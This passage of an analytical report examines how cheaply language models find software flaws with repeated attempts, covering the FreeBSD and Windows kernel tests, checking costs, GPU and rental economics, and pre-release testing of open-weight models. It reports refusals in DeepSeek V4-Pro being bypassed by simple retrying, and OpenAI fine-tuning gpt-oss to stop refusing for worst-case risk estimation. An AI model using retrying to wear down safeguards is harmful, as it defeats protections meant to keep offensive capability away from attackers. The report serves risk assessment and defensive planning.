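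Comparing the runs can help, because real flaws tend to recur. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) scanned the same code five times with each of several models. Of the 158 known flaws that the models found at least once, 134 appeared in all five scans, compared with only 22 of the 161 other reports. Keeping only what appears every time would remove 86% of the other reports and lose 15% of those known flaws. But the list of known flaws came from a scanner that Snyk sells, so some of the other reports may be real flaws. The same rule would have discarded the flaw that o3 found in 8% of Heelan's runs.

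*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes three rounds of tests with six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw. In one of the plugins, no model found the flaw in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, at 63%, and no other model exceeded 50%. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves, did about as well as the other leading models. The models' reports contained so many findings that checking them by hand could become a burden.

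### A flaw in FreeBSD

In March 2026, the developers of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, fixed a 17-year-old flaw that could let an outsider take control of a machine over the network. FreeBSD's advisory (2026) credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". The flaw became famous on April 7, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented it as a leading example of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected partners.

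Anthropic's scaffold first has the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. Separate agents then examine the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions and submits either a report with a demonstration of the flaw or a statement that it found nothing. Another agent filters out trivial findings. On the operating system OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

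AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, soon argued that much cheaper models could do similar work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight such models the vulnerable FreeBSD function and some background on how it handles network data. All eight, including the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, recognized the flaw in a single reply. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, an argument AISLE also uses to sell its tools.

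A model that reported a vulnerability in every function would also have passed this test. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired code, Fort ran six of the models on that code three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in all three of their runs, so a majority vote over each model's runs would have given the same wrong answer.

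Pointing a model at the right code also removes most of the search. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that finding a known flaw this way is not the same as finding it in a large codebase without guidance. A model that can recognize a flaw may still fail many times before it looks at the right files with the right assumptions. Fort acknowledges that the eight-model test was narrower than a search.

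Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test of five models, with eight tries each. When the models received the whole file, only GPT-5.4 gave the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding, in two of its eight tries. When they received just the function, four of the five identified the flaw in at least seven tries. This supports the objection, but the post's text and tables give different results for DeepSeek, the prompt was deliberately simple, and Semgrep sells code-scanning products.

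A more elaborate scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, did better. A model writes a security briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its own reports over several rounds. Given the whole vulnerable file, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3-32B in one.

Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with the closed model GPT-5.4 nano. Hundreds of reports survived the review stage. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants, and some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Running the models for this scan and AISLE's other experiments that weekend cost under $100 in total, not counting the human review.

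### Fifty files and two open-weight models

AISLE's scanner reads each file separately, so adding more files doesn't make a flaw harder to detect, but it does add false reports. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using two open-weight models that each fit on a consumer graphics card, though most of the runs used a hosting service. The test is independent of AISLE, but clearbluejar sells a course on this way of working and so has a commercial interest.

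| | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws from the first scan | 157 | 173 |
| Reports that passed the review stage | 30 | 21 |
| The FreeBSD flaw in the first run | Missed in the scan | Found, then dropped in review |
| The FreeBSD flaw on repetition | Found in 17 of 17 scans | Kept in 11 of 14 reviews |
| Reports left after an added filter | 5 | 4 |

After one run, both models seemed to have failed. Gemma had dismissed the flaw on the basis of a safety check that is not in the code. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had described the flaw correctly, but only one of its three review rounds accepted the report. More runs showed that Gemma's miss was unusual and that gpt-oss-20b usually keeps the report after review.

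These repetitions were easier than a full search because Gemma's 17 scans covered only the vulnerable file, and the 14 reviews by gpt-oss-20b started from a report of the flaw. They show that the models can usually find the flaw or keep a report of it, but someone who didn't already know about the flaw would have had to scan all 50 files again and read the results.

Those results were mostly wrong. The trainer checked all 30 of Gemma's reports against the code, and only one described a real defect, unrelated to the FreeBSD flaw. The added filter has the same model trace each report back to a point where an attacker could reach the code, and rejects the report if it finds no such path. This cut the 30 reports to five, all of which still needed checking by hand. Since none of the 30 described the FreeBSD flaw, the trainer gave the filter a separate report of it, which the filter kept all five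 times. A test on one known flaw is weak evidence that the filter keeps reports of real flaws, particularly since the trainer designed the filter after seeing the false reports.

### What a demonstration proves

An agent can avoid many false reports by running the code. In an August 2026 post for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security engineer Niels Provos describes a workflow in which an agent looks for a possible flaw in the source code and then tries to trigger it. With the open-weight model GLM 5.1, the workflow found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and confirmed it with a test program. Runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens and cost about as much as runs with Claude Sonnet, roughly $30 each. GLM 5.1 ran on its developer's servers, and a smaller Qwen model that Provos tried could not run the workflow.

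This kind of check discards real flaws that the model fails to demonstrate, and it can still leave more findings than people can handle. The system in *Antiproof* (2026) found 17,574 possible flaws in 50 open-source projects and accepted proofs that 510 were exploitable. For lack of time, its developers selected only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure.

A crash shows that a bug exists, but not that it matters for security. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 reported in the Firefox browser were real, which they credit to a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs. Firefox's developers still had to decide which bugs were dangerous, and Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 of the 112 as accepted vulnerabilities.

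Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows how much work remains after the search. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before any checking. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, some without outside review, and the maintainers had repaired 629. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace.

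The 94.2% may not apply to the other candidates, since the firms concentrate on the most serious ones. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questioned an earlier version of the figure because Anthropic's records then listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. Those counts are weak evidence of a high error rate, because a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false and repairs take time. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

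The models' severity ratings are less reliable. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings in Garrity's comparison as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which compares 24 model configurations on real code, also reports that models typically overstate severity. A user who starts with the reports rated most severe may therefore spend much of their time on minor bugs.

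### The Windows kernel benchmark

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 components of the Windows kernel to search for vulnerabilities, one at a time, as compiled programs without source code. Each agent had analysis tools and an isolated copy of Windows to crash, but no hint about where to look. It could write up to three million tokens per component and had to support each report with a program that crashes the kernel. The researchers' system then ran that program on four fresh copies of Windows, and a model judged whether the crash matched the agent's explanation and whether the bug was new.

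| Model | Weights | Reports | Unique bugs | Share of reports that were unique bugs | Model cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 138 | 116 | 84% | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 65 | 56 | 86% | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 42 | 25 | 60% | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 24 | 19 | 79% | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | 15 | 47% | $2,478 | $165 |
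| GLM 5.3 | Open | 26 | 13 | 50% | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 7 | 4 | 57% | $92 | $23 |

The open-weight models found far fewer bugs than GPT-6 Sol, but DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug. Microsoft had published updates that blocked seven of DeepSeek's 19 crashes before the model's release, so the model could have learned of those flaws in training rather than discovered them. Excluding those seven crashes raises the cost to about $17 per bug, still the lowest in the table.

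GPT-6 Sol was also the judge, and an OpenAI grant supported the work. But the judge rejected all 30 reports in which the researchers had paired a real crash with a false explanation. People also reviewed its verdicts and corrected ten. Most of the rejected reports failed for mechanical reasons, such as a program that didn't build or didn't crash Windows.

Reaching the right code was often not enough to find a bug here. GLM 5.3 inspected 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a bug, but reported bugs in only 13. Many of the Windows bugs were evidently harder to recognize than the FreeBSD flaw, which was easy to spot once a model saw the right function. Together, the seven models found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft repaired over the following nine months, so a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that code is safe.

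DeepSeek found fewer bugs as it continued, with ten in its first million tokens per component, seven in the second and two in the third. The share of its reports that were unique bugs fell from 100% to 88% and then 33%. GPT-6 Sol found 43 more bugs in its last million tokens.

Starting a new search may work better than continuing an old one. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol search all 12 components 11 times, with different analysis tools and a limit of two million tokens. The runs found an average of 29 bugs each that still crashed a version of Windows from nine months later. Together they found 125 different ones, over four times the average for a single run, for about 11 times the work. The different tools may explain some of the variety. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the search with DeepSeek, though its low price makes it the most attractive model for repeated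 runs.

### The cost of a confirmed finding

The costs in the table cover only the searching models, and leave out the judge and the copies of Windows. Pesoli and colleagues, some of whom work for security companies, argue that checking belongs in the total. They use the term bugonomics for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. Their basic formula is

cost per confirmed finding = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share confirmed)

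The cost of checking includes every report, even the false ones. In an example from Pesoli and colleagues, an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each of the 112 Firefox reports and charges $100 to $250 an hour. Checking them all would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. The times and hourly rates are assumptions, since neither Anthropic nor Mozilla, Firefox's developer, published the actual cost.

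At the same rates, checking Gemma's 30 FreeBSD reports would cost between $1,500 and $15,000 and reveal one real defect. The trainer's bill for both models, including every repetition, was about $12. The filter that left five reports would reduce the checking cost to between $250 and $2,500, but the saving would be useful only if the filter kept the report of the real defect.

A model that is cheaper to run can therefore cost more overall once the cost of checking its reports is included. The example below compares two imaginary models, first with a person checking each report for $100 and then with an automatic check for $1.

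| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating one report | $1 | $50 |
| Share of reports confirmed | 5% | 50% |
| Cost per confirmed finding, human check | $2,020 | $300 |
| Cost per confirmed finding, automatic check | $40 | $102 |

A cheap model is a better choice than an expensive one only when its reports are also cheap to check. An automatic check, such as a crash test, is therefore especially valuable to someone who runs a small model many times.

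The Windows results change in the same way. If having a person check each report cost $100, the cost per bug would rise from $11 to $137 for DeepSeek and from $37 to $156 for GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek's bugs would then be only 12% cheaper than GPT-6 Sol's, down from 70%. Each bug would cost $379 with Kimi K3 and $586 with GLM 5.3. Running DeepSeek at home would save little, because each confirmed bug would still cost $126 even if the tokens were free.

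## What repeated attempts cost, and what that means for open release

When checking an answer takes little effort, the number of attempts a user can make depends on how much money and time each attempt takes. Local inference would make that number unlimited for anyone who downloads a model only if the model ran on hardware people own, another attempt cost almost nothing, no provider could restrict or watch its use, and more attempts brought more success. Small models come close to meeting these conditions on tasks with a reliable check, but their attempts still take time. The strongest open models fall short because few people own hardware that can run them.

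### Time on one graphics card

Suppose each attempt generates a million tokens on a graphics card that produces 50 tokens per second and draws 400 watts. One attempt then takes 5.6 hours and uses about 2.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs 27 cents at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the US commercial rate that Knoop and Holtmann (2026) use in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*. Making 250 attempts, as Brown and colleagues did for each issue, would cost $67 in electricity but take 58 days.

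A card can also work on several attempts at once, which is called batching. The card has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but one read can serve many attempts. If batching raised the total speed to 500 tokens per second at the same power, the 250 attempts would take about six days and $7 of electricity.

Knoop and Holtmann measured how fast Nvidia's consumer cards run small open-weight models. The table applies their results for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, to the same 250 million tokens. Each measured speed is the total across several requests running at once.

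| Model and workload | Tokens generated per second | Time for 250 million tokens | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, one attempt at a time | 50 | 58 days | $67 |
| Assumed, with batching | 500 | 6 days | $7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2,000-token prompts | 1,683 | 1.7 days | $2 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000-token prompts | 411 | 7 days | $7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000-token prompts | about 95 | 31 days | $34 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32,000-token prompts | 100 | 29 days | – |
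| gpt-oss-20b, 64,000-token prompts, two cards | 40 | 72 days | – |

Batching works well with short prompts, but much of the benefit disappears with long ones. In the tests with 8,000 tokens or more, each request had a long prompt and a reply of at most 512 tokens, so the card spent much of its time processing the prompt. An agent mostly rereads the same conversation at every step, and the software can cache its earlier calculations, so an agent should do better than the results in the last three rows. But cached conversations take up memory, which limits how many long attempts fit on the card at once.

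In the experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the median attempt at the hard tasks took 73 minutes with Qwen3.8 27B quantized to 8 bits. Running one attempt at a time on a 96 GB card, the quantized model generated 41.5 tokens per second, compared with 23.3 for the full version. The median attempt used 11.2 million tokens, but the model wrote only about 150,000 of them and read the rest, much of it repeatedly. Writing 150,000 tokens at 41.5 tokens per second takes about an hour, so reading and running commands seem to have added relatively little time.

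Reading the input would take much longer without a cache. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, Qwen3-8B running on an RTX 5090 took 0.45 seconds to start answering an 8,000-token prompt, a reading speed of about 18,000 tokens per second. At that speed, reading 11.2 million tokens would take about ten minutes. A model with 27 billion parameters might need more than half an hour.

At 73 minutes each, 250 attempts take about 13 days. This is less than 58 days because the attempts are shorter, even though the card is slightly slower than the one in the first example.

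Checking the results takes time too. Running 40 generated tests on each of 250 patches takes 28 hours at ten seconds per test, or three and a half hours with eight tests running at a time.

The electricity, by contrast, costs little. All 360 attempts in the experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues took about 100 hours in total. At 400 watts, that is $4.80 of electricity, or just over one cent per attempt.

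Each further gain in success also takes longer to reach. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, each tenfold increase in attempts brought a similar gain. At 73 minutes per attempt, ten attempts take half a day, 100 take five days and 1,000 would take seven weeks.

In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, written for the consultancy TrustedSec, McGrath (2026) gave local models 100 attempts at each of eight exercises on a deliberately insecure practice website. Each attempt allowed at most ten exchanges. The website ran on the same machine, and the software restarted it after a crash so the models could keep trying. McGrath first planned to test 21 models, then eight, and settled on six after a week because further testing brought too little for the computing it used. McGrath had already excluded a few models, including gpt-oss-20b, because they could not reliably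 use the tools, a problem that extra attempts do little to fix.

### What the card costs

Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. By September 1, 2026, the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* puts the cheapest air-cooled cards at no less than three times the list price, which would be about $6,000. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports in its fourth-quarter update that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months.

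A $5,000 card used continuously for two years costs 29 cents an hour, about six times as much as the electricity. Including the card raises the cost of the 250 attempts in the first example from $67 to about $460. If the card is idle half the time, its cost per hour of use doubles. Someone who already owns the card for games can ignore its price and pays almost nothing for another attempt.

The higher prices also weaken the case for buying a card to save money. In January 2026, Knoop and Holtmann calculated how long an RTX 5090 would take to pay for itself:

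days = price of the card ÷ (tokens per day × saving per token)

At 30 million tokens a day, a $2,000 graphics card for local inference would pay for itself in 292 days compared with using GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model. A $5,000 card would take two years, which is its entire assumed lifespan. Local inference is also reported to cost 40 to 200 times less than budget services, but that figure covers only electricity.

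Repeated attempts don't require the fastest card, since nobody is waiting for each answer. In January, the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti generated more tokens per second per dollar of its price than the RTX 5090 on short prompts. But the 5060 Ti has only 16 GB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 GB at 8 bits per weight, which is too much for this card, and 14 GB at 4 bits, which leaves little room for a long conversation. Smaller models fit easily, but the Qwen models with four and nine billion parameters solved none of the hard tasks that García-Carrasco and colleagues set.

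Quantization therefore makes a larger model affordable, usually with a small loss of accuracy. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, a 4-bit format made Qwen3-8B 1.6 times as fast, cut its energy use by 41% and lowered its benchmark scores by about two percentage points. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5 27B succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for the full version.

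A second graphics card helps most when it works independently. Two RTX 5090s sharing one copy of Qwen3-8B were only 1.29 times as fast as one card on 8,000-token prompts, because the cards had to keep exchanging data. Separate attempts don't need to exchange data, so if the model fits on one card, each card can run its own copy and two cards can make twice as many attempts in the same time.

### Renting the larger open models

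Models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are far too large for a consumer graphics card. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 250 GB. Eight RTX 5090s could hold it, but they would cost $40,000 together and have almost no memory left for the conversation. Most people who use models of this size therefore pay a company per token or rent suitable machines by the hour.

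Renting can still be cheap. In July 2026, AISI compared the cost of 100-million-token runs on its simulated networks, using the prices advertised by each model's developer.

| Model | Weights | Cost of one run | Runs for $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | about $85 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | almost 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | 71 |

Comparing costs per token can mislead because one model may need more tokens than another to finish the same task. AISI therefore also compared costs per task, using shorter security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The open models' costs may differ in practice because AISI ran them through other providers.

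Running DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times may not achieve more than running Opus 4.5 once. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on average, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. More runs might help if DeepSeek stops because it sometimes loses track of a long task, but not if it always stops at a step it cannot complete. AISI writes that it cannot tell from its results which explanation is right.

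Renting a large model can cost less than running a small one at home. At the speed of the quantized Qwen3.8 27B, using 100 million tokens takes about 11 hours. The electricity costs about $0.50, but including the hourly cost of a $5,000 card brings the total to $3.60, compared with $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the card in the experiment had three times the memory of an RTX 5090. Still, renting might be cheaper for someone who doesn't already own a suitable card.

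Renting is often faster, too. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) ran the same benchmark with Mistral models on several local cards and through an online service. Both the free and paid versions of the service finished sooner than any of the cards.

The company running an online service can read a user's requests, limit them or close the account. This is a disadvantage for legitimate work too, because, as García-Carrasco and colleagues note, a laboratory would be very reluctant to send an outsider the source code of a program with an unrepaired flaw.

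A company that hosts an open model has less control than the developer of a closed one, because a customer it turns away can take the same model elsewhere. The customer can also rent a bare machine and install the model on it. Knoop and Holtmann rented all their GPUs this way, through an online marketplace where people offer their own hardware. The owner of such a machine knows someone is using it, but is less likely than a hosting company to track what the model is asked to do.

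### How fast prices fall

Inference prices have fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median decline was 73-fold per year, which halves the cost about every two months. An average that gave more weight to the more precise estimates was 32,000-fold, mainly because of one very expensive early model. Without the score level that model affected, the average was 27-fold. Epoch AI's estimates, which he cites, range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

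After a year, a $46 run would cost $5.11 if prices fell 9-fold and $0.63 if they fell 73-fold. These estimates compare the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score today with that of the cheapest one that reached it earlier. Most of the fall may come from newer models that do the same work with fewer parameters or fewer tokens. The price of running one particular model, which these estimates don't measure, probably falls more slowly.

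A model can become cheaper to use after its release. Better software can serve more requests on the same machine, someone can publish a quantized version, and hosting companies can compete on price. If the cost per attempt fell ninefold, the money that once paid for one attempt would pay for nine. On DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's curve for SWE-bench Lite, that would raise coverage from 16% to about 31%.

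Home users have not benefited as consistently. The RTX 5090's price rose 2.5-fold in less than two years, which outweighed the 1.6-fold speedup from 4-bit quantization.

### Testing a model before its release

A developer who tests a model with only one attempt per task before publishing its weights will underestimate what users can do with it. Wei and colleagues showed this in an experiment that used less than $36 of computing. The test result also reflects current prices, but the weights will remain available as attempts get cheaper.

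If a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can monitor or ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that releasing the weights permanently gives up these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Repeated attempts can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as increase a model's success.

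Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied the worst that someone might do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They note that earlier reports on open models, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

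The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with a separate set of professional-level puzzles kept for the final test. Training improved the model's score on the professional-level set only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below OpenAI's closed model o3. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Many failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches or guessed the answer.

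Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who simply keeps trying. They fitted this formula to the measured results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. At α = 0.5, a hundred attempts help only as much as ten independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. From this, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75% coverage on the professional set.

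They call the estimate naive, and it could easily be too low. The formula uses the same p for every puzzle, so it leaves out the nearly impossible ones that slow the rise in coverage.

Wallace and colleagues write that so many attempts may be feasible for well-resourced attackers working on a private copy, but attackers may not need many resources. Making 367 attempts would take 19 days on a single card at 73 minutes each, or cost about $100 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's $0.28 per task. Both figures come from other models and tasks, and the $0.28 applies to tasks that DeepSeek always solved, so harder ones would probably cost more. But an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on training could afford 367 attempts, so a test based on such an attacker should allow many attempts too.

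OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the specially trained model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model able to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open models could already do in biology, and found that another open model scored about as well on most of its tests.

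Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when each new model is compared with its predecessors, a series of small improvements can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Falling prices make this problem worse, because the older models used as the baseline also become more useful.

Outside testers often can't examine an open model until it is too late to prevent the release. In July 2026, AISI planned to test the open model Kimi K3 once its developer had published the weights. Defenders can still use the results of such a test to learn what to prepare for.

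A more informative test would record the success rate after one, ten, 100 and perhaps several hundred attempts, along with the cost of each success. McGrath's exercises show why a few attempts are not enough to measure even the single-attempt success rate. With ten attempts, success rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two successes, which could easily be chance. Running hundreds of attempts on many tasks is expensive, but a developer can run fewer and estimate the success rates for higher numbers of attempts, as OpenAI did, if it also reports the estimate's uncertainty.

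### Defenders, closed models and live targets

One reply to these concerns is that defenders gain just as much from cheap attempts. They can search their own code before an attacker does, and an open model lets them do it without sending that code to anyone. Pesoli and colleagues expect the larger near-term effect to be on defensive work, because models make it cheaper to understand code, reproduce flaws and draft fixes.

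The same paper shows that the benefit is uneven because finding flaws becomes cheaper, while repairing them still depends on people. Maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners reported. Many open-source maintainers are unpaid and can't afford to run large searches themselves. An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to repair all the dangerous ones and get users to install the repairs. Defenders may have little time to do this. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of flaws known to have been exploited, in which attackers had already used 29% by the day the flaws were officially published.

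However, cheaper discovery of flaws doesn't increase attacks in direct proportion, because attackers can also steal passwords or deceive employees, which is often easier than finding a new flaw. An attacker who already has an easier way in gains little from another 250 attempts by a language model. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with stolen or misused credentials and 16% with phishing.

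Another reply is that closed models also improve with more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found this for six closed models, and a strong model may solve in one attempt what a weaker one solves in a hundred. Releasing weights adds little risk if attackers can already do more with a closed model. But a closed model's provider has a record of repeated use, and can notice the pattern and stop it. The total cost also rises with every attempt. At $85 each, 250 runs would cost over $21,000, compared with about $300 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Providers may not catch everyone, but they can tighten their controls after a mistake.

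The open models that AISI tested trailed closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks, so defenders can use the stronger closed models first. Repeated attempts could shorten that lead, but only on tasks that an open model already solves occasionally. A user can retry those tasks instead of waiting for a better model.

Attackers are least able to repeat attempts against live targets. Wallace and colleagues argue that needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden. This protects a company's network better than it protects widely used software, which an attacker can download and search for months on a private machine. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore give more weight to its success after hundreds of attempts on downloadable software than to the same result on a simulated network, because defenders of a real network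 might have stopped it after the first few attempts.
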